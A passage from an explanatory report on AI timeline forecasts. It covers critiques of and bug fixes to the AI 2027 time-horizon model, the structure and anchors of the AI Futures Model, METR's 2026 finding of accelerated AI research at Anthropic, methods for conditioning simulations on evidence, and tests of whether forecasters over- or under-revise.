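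When t reaches d/α, the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. With the authors' central values (d = 4.5 months, α = 0.1), this happens after 45 months. A constant doubling time would produce only ten doublings in that period. For later dates, such as 2030, the equation gives meaningless complex numbers. The original model fixed α at 10%, with no uncertainty, although the result depends heavily on it. At 5%, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months instead of 45.

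The starting horizon H₀ does not appear in d/α, so changing it does not change the date when the curve reaches infinity. A Reddit user tested this by cutting the model's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

AI Futures Project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also assume a longer first doubling time. In its view, the difficulty of the next doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so a less capable AI is at an earlier point on the same curve, where doublings take longer. The whole curve then shifts to later dates.

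A smaller error shows how this affects the level repair. Suppose the horizon was really 7.5 minutes instead of 15, and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of about 256 hours, which is ten doublings from 15 minutes.

| Treatment of the lower start | Delay to a superhuman coder |
|---|---|
| Constant doubling time of 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Shrinking doubling time, with only the start lowered | 1.6 months |
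| Shrinking doubling time, with the whole curve shifted | 5 months |

Lowering only the starting level makes the error look almost harmless, because the model adds the missing doubling at the end, where doublings are shortest. Shifting the curve adds it at the beginning, where doublings take longer. The reply therefore gives a sensible way to correct the starting level, but it also confirms that the published model would have given wrong results to a user who changed only that value.

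The two sides' dispute over the curve's shape is about what makes long tasks hard. AI Futures Project defines the horizon by how long tasks take humans, so an AI that succeeds on at least 80% of human tasks of every length has no upper limit to its horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing and better algorithms, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The group also argues that very long tasks all require the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that learns to manage four-month projects may have less left to learn before it can manage eight-month ones.

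titotal doubts this because the internet has many tutorials for short tasks and few examples of year-long ones, and today's AI learns from examples. He also notes that the original write-up had declined to endorse the argument from infinite horizons. The authors admit that their thinking at the time was underdeveloped, though they now believe they should have given superexponential growth more weight. Even if they are right that growth must eventually become superexponential, that does not fix the rate. When Lifland estimated the difficulty of various doublings without looking at the implications for the curve, his answers implied that each takes about 7% less effort than the last between hours and weeks, and 30% less between weeks and years.

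Past data cannot settle the question either. METR's report had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two curves to them almost equally well, each with three adjustable values. By 2030, one curve reaches an infinite horizon and the other reaches a horizon of a few months. He then drew six possible futures and worked out when each would reach the horizon that Jurkovic or Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need.

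| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Reaches 10 years (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Constant doubling at the 2024–25 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| titotal's gently accelerating curve | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Constant doubling at METR's long-term rate | 2031 | 2035 |
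| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorses none of these curves, and some require a reader to ignore inconvenient data points. Even so, the spread makes it hard to defend moving a date by exactly three or eleven months. A forecaster who is unsure which curve applies can be wrong by years in either direction while agreeing with everyone else about the pace so far.

titotal also ran the model backwards, a check called a backcast. If its equations described how AI speeds up research, they should have given believable values for earlier years. For 2022 they gave a research speed of about 0.6, where 1 means research without AI, so AI would have been slowing research down before it was much use to anyone. The authors themselves had estimated a speedup of 3% to 30% for 2022 to 2024.

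AI Futures Project traced this to a bug. The model began with a research speed of 1.1 and rose to 8.5 at the superhuman coder. The code multiplied the whole speed by a steady factor, so halfway along it was the geometric mean of the two values:

√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06

Lifland had meant to apply the steady factor only to the part above 1:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The model therefore included far too much help from AI in the middle years. Correcting this moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder nine months later. The corrected superexponential curve also fitted past horizons much better, but the authors attribute this largely to luck because they had not checked the fit before publication. The exponential curve fitted the earliest data less well after the correction.

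The authors consider backcasts useful but not decisive, because METR's trend joins three sets of tasks with different properties. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the dispute to how closely a model should match past data, and finds titotal too strict in several places. But in this case the backcast revealed a real error without new data about AI.

The median for Lifland's version of the time-horizon model moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after the authors dealt with the problems raised by two critics, titotal and Peter Johnson, and made a few improvements of their own. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. This 27-month shift in the median is more than twice the eleven months by which a lasting pace of 0.65 delays the start of the takeoff. Lifland's overall forecast moved less because his own median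 was already 2030.

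## How is a simulation model updated on new evidence?

A simulation model's dates can move when forecasters change a parameter, such as today's uplift, or the equations that connect the parameters. Repairs to the equations accounted for much of the 27-month shift in Lifland's version of the old timeline model. AI Futures Project has since replaced that model with a larger simulation, the AI Futures Model. In November 2026, METR's study of Anthropic produced a result that had a very low probability under the new model. The forecasters then had to decide whether to change only the parameters or to doubt the equations too.

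### How the AI Futures Model works

The central quantity in the AI Futures Model is effective compute, which is the computing used to train an AI, adjusted for how good the algorithms are:

log(effective compute) = log(training compute) + log(software efficiency)

If better algorithms let a company reach the same ability with a tenth of the computing power, software efficiency rises tenfold. Effective compute also rises tenfold if the company keeps using the same number of chips. The forecasters supply projections of computing power and the number of human researchers, and the simulation calculates software efficiency as it runs.

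The model begins with coding labour, which human programmers and AI agents supply together. As effective compute rises, the share of coding tasks that AI can do grows along an S-shaped curve. The forecasters set the curve's ceiling above 100%, because otherwise humans would always do a few tasks better.

Coding labour and computing power determine how many experiments a company can run. Neither can fully replace the other, so ten times as much coding labour yields much less than ten times as many experiments. How much a company learns from its experiments also depends on research taste, which is judgement about which experiments to run and how to interpret them. Lifland's median assumption is that the best researcher's taste is worth four times as much as the median researcher's. AI's research taste improves with effective compute, at a rate each forecaster estimates.

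More experiments and better research taste raise software efficiency. Higher efficiency raises effective compute, which makes AI better at coding and research taste, and the cycle repeats. Takeoff happens in a simulation run if this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

As with the old model, each forecaster gives a range for every uncertain parameter, and thousands of runs produce a distribution of dates. This distribution reflects uncertainty about the parameters but not about the equations, which are the same in every run. Since August 2026, the distribution has also assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down.

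### The rebuild of December 2025

When AI Futures Project introduced the model at the end of December 2025, the median date for full automation of coding became roughly three years later than before. The group said this was mostly because it now expected AI to speed up research less in the years before full automation.

Some of that change came from new data, since METR's first trial had led the forecasters to lower their estimates of uplift. The equations had also changed. The old forecast drew a curve between two guessed research speeds and used separate models for the timeline and the takeoff. The new code calculates the speed at each moment from the tasks that AI can do and the computing available for experiments, and each run continues from the present through to superintelligence.

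When a forecaster changes both the model and its data, it can be impossible to say exactly how many years each change contributed to the shift in the forecast date. Suppose the old model gives 2028 with the old data and 2029 with the new data, while the new model gives 2030 with the old data and 2032 with the new. The new data account for one year of the four-year delay if the forecaster updates the data first, but two years if the forecaster changes the model first. The forecaster should therefore report all four dates.

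The authors changed the equations again in August 2026. The simulation now includes the time needed to train an AI with new algorithms before those algorithms bring any benefit, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. They also removed a shortcut that treated the present rate of progress as if AI were not yet contributing to it. The shortcut was harmless when AI contributed almost nothing, but by 2026 it was making the predicted dates too early.

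### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

To predict when an Automated Coder will arrive, the simulation needs an estimate of how much effective compute one requires. The December version derived this from the time horizon. In the August update, AI Futures Project described two serious weaknesses of that method: nobody knows which time horizon an Automated Coder would have, and the predicted dates depend heavily on the disputed shape of the curve. The group therefore added two alternative methods and called all three "anchors".

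| Anchor | What the forecasters extrapolate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | The length of coding tasks that AI can complete | The horizon of an Automated Coder is unknown |
| Uplift | How much AI speeds up coding at AI companies | Present uplift is hard to measure |
| Revenue | The leading AI developer's revenue at each level of ability | Profit margins and the share of computing that serves customers also affect revenue |

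The uplift anchor has a simple version that anyone can check by hand. In August, Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2, the doubling time of the part above 1 at five months, and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The number of doublings needed is:

log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.25

At five months each, the doublings take 21 months and end in May 2028. The full simulation also includes feedback from faster research, which shortens the later doublings. However, its typical uplift for an Automated Coder is higher, at 32.

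Kokotajlo's starting value of 2 is a compromise between very different estimates. METR's second trial had found uplifts of 1.04 and 1.22, which were probably too low, while an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. Seven months earlier, answers had averaged 1.25, so the part above 1 had grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, or by about 3.6 doublings. The forecasters thought that Anthropic's newest model was unusually far ahead of the company's trend, so they spread this growth over about a year, which gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo lengthened it to five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

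One argument is that the doubling time is about right even if employees exaggerate, unless the exaggeration is growing. But the doubling time depends heavily on a small starting number. If the true uplift in the earlier survey was 1.5 instead of 1.25, there was one fewer doubling, and the doubling time is nearly five months instead of 3.5. METR (2026) reviewed another use of such a survey in May and concluded that its results provided little evidence because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

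For the revenue anchor, the forecasters used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many tests into one measure of ability. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year. They expected revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year, then guessed how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn.

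### Are the three anchors independent?

Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from all three anchors. He wrote that he had guessed the parameters without calculating what they implied, and that the agreement made him somewhat more confident.

How much more confident he should be depends on whether the three methods could all be wrong for the same reason. If each estimate has a typical error of σ and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is:

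σ × √((1 + 2ρ) / 3)

If three methods each have a typical error of 12 months and their errors are uncorrelated, their average has a typical error of about 7 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average has a typical error of nearly 11 months, so the two extra methods barely reduce the error.

The anchors use different data. If Anthropic's staff exaggerate their uplift, the company's revenue and its AI's score on METR's tasks don't change. But revenue and uplift are still linked, because companies pay for AI partly because it speeds up coding. One person also chose all three sets of parameters while already holding a view about the date. The forecasters acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland looked at results from the simple uplift model before settling his parameters.

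Kokotajlo mentioned that a fourth method, rescaling AI 2027 by its pace multiplier, gave a similar result. This adds little independent evidence, because the multiplier already includes grades for uplift, revenue and the time horizon.

The anchors also share most of the simulation. They differ in how they decide how capable an Automated Coder must be, but all use the same projections of computing power and the same equations for research taste and feedback. An error in those parts would shift all three dates together, so agreement between the dates can't rule one out. In August, the forecasters said they felt somewhat more confident because their modelling and evidence had improved. Less than three months later, METR's result was unexpected under the model, whichever forecaster's parameters were used.

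### Filtering the runs

Forecasters can condition a simulation model on new evidence by filtering its runs. They draw thousands of sets of parameters, run the simulation with each to produce a possible history, discard the histories that don't match what has happened, and take the new forecast dates from the rest.

This invented example uses 1,000 runs of a very simple model. In each run, the part of AI-attributable acceleration above 1 doubles at a constant rate. The last column gives the number of months from May.

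| Number of runs | Acceleration in May | Doubling time | Acceleration in November | Acceleration reaches 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1.1 | 6 months | 1.2 | Month 39 |
| 365 | 1.2 | 6 months | 1.4 | Month 33 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 2 months | 1.8 | Month 13 |
| 15 | 1.2 | 3 months | 1.8 | Month 16 |

Before filtering, the median arrival across all runs is month 39. Researchers then measure an acceleration of 1.8 in November. Only 35 runs match, and their median is month 13. If acceleration is also known to have been 1.2 in May, 15 runs remain and the median rises to month 16. A higher figure for May makes the forecast later because growth from 1.2 to 1.8 is slower than growth from 1.1 to 1.8.

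Statisticians call this filtering method approximate Bayesian computation. It does not require a formula for how likely the observation is under each set of parameters, which is often impossible to work out for a complicated simulation. The method is approximate because a run hardly ever matches an observation exactly, so the user has to accept runs within some tolerance. Narrowing the tolerance removes runs that fit poorly but leaves few to work with.

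History matching, which engineers developed to fit models of oil reservoirs to past production, is more cautious. Its users rule out parameter values that are clearly incompatible with the data, without claiming to know how probable the remaining ones are. They also allow for the model being wrong. Even with its best possible parameter values, a simulation will not reproduce the world exactly, and the remaining gap is its model discrepancy:

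observation = output with the best parameters + model discrepancy + measurement error

To decide whether a run is compatible with the data, users of history matching commonly calculate its implausibility:

implausibility = |observation − output| / √(measurement variance + discrepancy variance)

Modellers usually discard a run if its implausibility is above 3. In the invented example, the observation was 1.8 and some runs reached 1.4. If measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the model is perfect, those runs have an implausibility of 4 and are discarded. If model discrepancy has a standard deviation of 0.2, their implausibility falls to 1.8 and they stay. The runs at 1.2 also stay, at 2.7, so the observation rules out none of the runs. The allowance for model discrepancy therefore matters as much as the observation, and modellers have to set it largely by judgement.

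AI Futures Project makes informal allowances of this kind. In August, Lifland set his dates later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes, though by less than he had with the old model. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. Both adjustments moved the forecasts later, whereas the November surprise was in the direction of earlier dates.

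### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their report on 5 November. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's text, lists what they could examine, including test scores for unreleased models, records of training methods and computing power, the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and interviews with staff. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

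METR estimated from scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI that progress had sped up 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers statistical uncertainty about the trend in scores. On the broader question of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks, most of the METR staff involved settled on about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

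The estimate depends partly on models that the public cannot test. Anthropic had finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 for its total acceleration when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. (The 1.7 that AI Futures Project later used is a different quantity, which covers only the acceleration due to AI.)

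METR was very uncertain about its 80% figure for AI's share of the current acceleration, and thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted researchers and did little research entirely on its own.

In informal Slack polls, employees said the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and faster individuals do not speed up a whole company by the same factor.

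METR also gave reasons why it could be wrong in either direction. The index mainly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, so the comparison could exaggerate the acceleration. But some growth rates had risen again recently, and the index had sometimes understated the growth in AI's practical effects. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study, and it was not confident about this.

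Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

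His agreement is some reassurance that METR did not misread the data, although nobody outside can check him either. METR was at least free to disagree with the company. It concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### What the filtered model gave

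To use METR's result, Lifland and colleagues needed only the acceleration due to AI, which is about 1.7 based on METR's central figures of 1.9 and 80%. Even in Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive, fewer than 4% of runs had an acceleration that high in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues kept the runs that matched METR's estimate. In these, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, only three months later. When they also required an acceleration of 1.2 in May, the dates became later, for the same reason as in the invented example. In most runs selected on the November figure alone, the acceleration had risen even faster between May and November.

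The authors compared the filtered model with several simpler calculations:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, with 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
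| A small model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The research-taste method assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent rate, with no further speedup from automation. It gives a date of July or September, depending on whether the forecasters allow for uncertainty in the parameters. The filtered model predicts faster progress because it includes further automation, and because AI usually starts with better research taste in the runs that pass the filter. In the typical passing run, AI's taste already matched a median human researcher's in September 2026.

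The other methods have their own assumptions. Uplift per ECI point gives December if the staff-reported uplift is accurate, and July if AI had contributed nothing significant until a year earlier. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if software improvements alone can sustain a takeoff. The slowest method relies on what staff report, which may be too high, but assumes exponential growth, which the authors think may be too slow.

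Most of the simple methods point to 2027, so the conclusion does not depend on the simulation. But these methods are not independent of each other, because they extrapolate the same recent spurt at one or two companies. If that spurt was partly temporary, nearly all of their dates are too early. The overall forecast, that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive sometime in 2027, is less extreme than the filtered model's February median.

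METR's figure is also far less exact than a filter at 1.7 suggests. If AI's share is kept at 80%, AI-attributable acceleration would be 1.4 at the low end of METR's interval for the test scores and 2.4 at the high end. If AI's share was 50%, the central estimate would be 1.45.

That uncertainty can change a filtered forecast greatly when the observation had a low probability in the model. In the invented example, suppose that a reading of 1.8 is five times as likely if the true value is 1.8 as if it is 1.4, and impossible if it is 1.2. The 35 runs at 1.8 then have a combined weight of 35 × 5 = 175, against 365 for the runs at 1.4, and the median becomes month 33 instead of month 13. In such a model, a modest overestimate by METR would be more likely than a true value so far into the tail.

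### When the model itself may be wrong

An observation in the far tail of the model's predictions could mean that something unlikely happened, that the measurement is wrong, or that the model's equations are wrong. Filtering can represent unlikely parameters, and a tolerance can represent measurement error, but filtering cannot add an equation that the model lacks.

Suppose that before November a reader gave a 90% chance that the model's equations were roughly right. If they were, an acceleration of 1.7 had a 4% chance. If they were wrong, it had a 30% chance. Afterwards, the chance that the equations are roughly right is:

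(0.9 × 0.04) / (0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.3) ≈ 0.55

Someone who only filters the runs keeps that chance at 100%. Filtering can also give a misleadingly narrow answer, because the runs that pass are those with whichever odd combination of parameters the forecaster considered least unlikely. After a surprise, the predicted date therefore depends on the far tails of 20 or more distributions, which nobody chooses with much care.

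Lifland and colleagues inferred that each recent ECI point multiplied AI's contribution to research by more than earlier points did. In the AI Futures Model, this growth is nearly exponential until AI gets close to an Automated Coder, and then speeds up. The steeper growth could therefore mean that an Automated Coder is closer than the forecasters thought, which the model can represent with different parameters. It could also mean that the model's curve has the wrong shape, and that AI can speed up research this much while still being far from automating all coding. Representing that would require different equations. Filtering the model's runs always leads to the first explanation, because no run has a differently shaped curve.

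To correct the error, the forecasters considered adjusting parameters as well as changing the model. They described the analysis as highly preliminary and drew no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidates for the error concerns coding by AIs that are close to being Automated Coders, which is the stage that Anthropic may have reached. Other weak points were known in August. The forecasters had not updated the model's input data since December 2025, and Halstead expected more spending on computing than those inputs implied. He also mentioned rumours that companies had gains in basic training still to come, which could raise progress in 2026 above its trend without any help from AI.

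METR staff had not expected a clear acceleration either, because improvements become harder to find and progress depends on growth in computing power. But Mowshowitz argues that forecasters could have updated months earlier if they had believed what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their own pace. If he is right, the forecasters erred partly in which evidence they trusted, and changing an equation would not fix that.

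Forecasters can test a filtered model on evidence they did not use to filter it. In the runs that survived filtering, AI typically matched the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. The August update mentions preliminary results from P-Zero Research, in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. These results modestly support those runs. A poor result would have suggested that the model reached the right acceleration for the wrong reason.

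### Objections to the inference from Anthropic

The economics and AI blogger Karthik Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind about what followed from them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he objects mainly to the step from automated AI research to AI that is good at everything. METR studied only how AI speeds up AI research, whereas Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. People who expect a long delay often accept that AI will automate AI research, but think it will then lack data from other fields, which someone has to collect in the real world.

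METR's result should hardly change anyone's view of how hard it is to get from automated research to general superintelligence, because the result was about equally likely whether that step is easy or hard. It can still bring forward the date of general superintelligence by bringing forward research automation, which comes first. A reader who expects the later step to take five years would keep that estimate and move the whole forecast earlier by as much as research automation has moved.

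A related objection is that test scores overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a post on the writer Ramez Naam's blog, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on real research tasks, which are messier than benchmarks. The length of task that AI could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's trend implied. Anthropic has not released comparable figures, so the post makes little use of its data and does not directly contradict METR. But METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and much of a Superhuman AI Researcher's work would not be well specified.

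Tadepalli also doubts that AI makes Anthropic's researchers as fast as the acceleration requires. His first explainer used a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which researchers working seven times as fast speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.6. He now finds the sevenfold speedup absurd, because it implies that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. The 98% figure assumes that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size, so that working seven times as fast is worth having 49 times as many people.

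OpenAI asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median answer, by Tadepalli's account, was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The same square-root rule turns this into a speedup of:

√(1 / 0.6) ≈ 1.3

In Greenblatt's model, that raises overall progress by only 10% to 12%. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be slightly higher. His comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic's staff, because OpenAI's question leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already gave, and the two companies' internal models may differ. OpenAI's question is still better than asking people for a multiple, because it makes them name something they would give up.

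He adds that Google DeepMind has caught up with its rivals' public models, although its reported level of research automation is closer to OpenAI's than to what METR describes at Anthropic. If better internal AI were already the main cause of fast progress, a company with weaker internal AI should have fallen further behind. This evidence is suggestive, but he grants that DeepMind may still trail on unreleased models.

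His remaining objection is about computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute. If experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, Greenblatt's model gives a 1.24-fold increase in overall progress with no change in AI's help. Tadepalli considers such growth very likely, because a company has good reason to give researchers more compute when they become more productive.

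By his own figure, this explains only part of METR's result. If the effects multiply, dividing 1.9 by 1.24 leaves a factor of about 1.5 for AI and everything else. The argument also partly supports METR, because if Anthropic bought more computing for experiments because AI had made its researchers more productive, some of the resulting progress is indirectly due to AI.

But the distinction matters a lot for a forecast, because AI can keep accelerating research as it improves, whereas a company can't keep increasing its experiment computing at twice the usual rate for long. The filtered model attributes the whole 1.7 to AI and carries it forward through the feedback loop. If a third of the extra speed came from a burst of spending, the runs that pass the filter grow too fast from the first month. Anthropic's figures for experiment computing since October 2025 would largely settle the question,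 and McCandlish said in November that the company planned to publish its own analysis of its speed.

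## Do forecasters revise too little or too much?

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the AI 2027 team moved their forecasts later by years and then earlier by years. Such a record can result from following strong evidence or from overreacting to weak evidence, and one person's history rarely shows which. Studies of many forecasters are more informative, and they find that people revise too little in some conditions and too much in others.

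### The record from April 2025 to November 2026

The record makes sense only if each author's forecasts for each milestone are tracked separately. The longest series, for artificial general intelligence (AGI), uses medians that AI Futures Project lists up to January 2026. The April 2026 figures come from applying the shift of about a year and a half that *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported.

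| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In nine months, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. Lifland attributes his July revision to METR's first trial with programmers and to corrections to the timeline model. His November revision followed early results from the new AI Futures Model. Kokotajlo revised in August after talking to Ryan Greenblatt, whose view of the evidence he broadly shared. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) explained that he had seen good arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have produced, by August,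 AIs that complete eight-hour tasks half the time. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no large jump.

From January 2026, the authors also gave medians for the Automated Coder.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

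In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues said that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from five and a half months to four. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this second change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier, which is roughly a third of his revision.

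Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed more in August about how late the milestone could be than their medians suggest. Lifland and colleagues gave 80% intervals of January 2027 to April 2030 for Kokotajlo and June 2027 to October 2070 for Lifland.

In November, the headline milestone changed again, to the Superhuman AI Researcher. Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues all expected it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The original date of 2027 had been Kokotajlo's most likely year but was earlier than his median, and other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten. The title of the November update, which said the intelligence explosion would happen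 in 2027 "after all", could therefore wrongly suggest that the original date had been right all along. The November forecast also has not been tested yet.

### How the press mixed up the figures

News reports in January 2026 made the 2025 revisions hard to follow. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* (2026) compared the scenario's 2027 date for superintelligence with a new date of 2034, suggesting a seven-year delay, though it also mentioned a delay of about three years. The 2027 date was an estimate of the most likely year, while 2034 was the new model's output with every parameter set to Lifland's median. AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had presented this output as Kokotajlo's view.

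Lifland's own view also differed somewhat from the model's output. His median for the Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's. His median for AGI was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because he thought the model made takeoff too slow.

Other reports changed the milestone or the statistic. A Japanese article by 一色 is headlined *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* ("Will AGI come in 2031 and ASI in 2034?"), but it gives May 2031 as the date for automated coding, with AGI-like ability beginning to appear. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* calls 2027 a "central estimate", which most readers would take to mean the median.

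### What a rational forecaster can expect

If a forecaster gives an event a 40% chance today but expects to give it 50% next month, the forecast should already be 50%. More precisely, the average of all the probabilities that the forecaster might hold next month, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal today's probability:

average of tomorrow's p = today's p

Even so, upward and downward revisions need not be equally common. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure of something and will learn the truth tomorrow. There is a 90% chance that the forecaster's probability will rise by 10 percentage points and a 10% chance that it will fall by 90, so the expected change is zero.

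The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2027. A median date can drift in a predictable direction while the milestone has not arrived. In the invented forecast made at the start of 2026 near the beginning of this report, arrival in 2026 had a 10% chance, arrival by the end of 2027 had a 30% chance, and the median was about the middle of 2029. If 2026 passes without an arrival and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median moves to the end of 2029. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 falls to 22%, balancing the 10% chance that it would have risen to certainty:

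0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.22 ≈ 0.30

People who look only at milestones that haven't arrived yet should expect median forecast dates to move slightly later. This effect was far too small to explain the 2025 revisions, because the authors had put very little probability on AGI arriving that year.

Lifland had previously made a long run of revisions in the other direction, towards earlier dates. His median forecast for AGI was 2060 in 2021 and 2050 in 2022, then 2038, 2035, 2032 and, by April 2025, 2031. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all five would go in the same direction about one time in 16, so the run is weak evidence that he was revising too slowly. He has said that in 2021 he was correcting for a bias towards early dates among people drawn to AI safety, and he may have overcorrected.

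But a run like this can also be rational. Suppose an obstacle has an 80% chance of taking one year to overcome and a 20% chance of taking 11 years, so the average is three years. Learning that it will take one year moves the estimate two years earlier, and learning that it will take 11 moves it eight years later. Because the first outcome is more likely, a forecaster who faces several such obstacles will usually revise earlier again and again. Greenblatt describes this effect in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an account of his revisions from spring 2026. His timeline would have become shorter even if one kind of progress had only matched his median expectation, because much of its length came from the chance that something would be very slow.

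### Comparing movement with certainty gained

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test for too much or too little revision in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). They measure movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. For a rational forecaster, the two are linked:

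average movement = average fall in p(1 − p)

The proof takes one line. If the probability is p today and q tomorrow, and the average of q is p, then:

average of (q − p)² = average of q² − p² = p(1 − p) − average of q(1 − q)

The equality also holds at every later step, so it holds for the whole path. Evidence that changes a forecaster's mind should, on average, also make the forecaster more certain.

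Take an invented path of 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The movement is:

0.3² + 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.19

Uncertainty falls by only 0.01, from 0.25 to 0.24. The forecaster revised a lot but ended almost as unsure as before, which is typical of overreaction. A path that rises from 0.5 to 1 in five steps of 0.1 has the opposite problem. Its movement is only 0.05, but its uncertainty falls by 0.25. That forecaster probably kept receiving evidence in the same direction and took in only part of it each time.

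Neither path proves anything by itself, because the equality is about averages. The forecaster who was 90% sure and then learned the truth made no mistake, yet movement in that situation is 0.81 one time in ten and 0.01 the other nine. The average is 0.09, which equals the fall in uncertainty, as the test requires. With 100 independent questions of this kind, the average movement would usually be within about 0.02 or 0.03 of 0.09. If it were 0.19, bad luck would be a poor explanation.

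Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to volunteers in a forecasting tournament and found that the volunteers' probabilities moved more than their gain in certainty justified. The volunteers may have overreacted to news, or their answers may have varied slightly and randomly from day to day, which adds movement even when a forecaster learns nothing. Greenblatt says his own probabilities often change when he thinks about them again.

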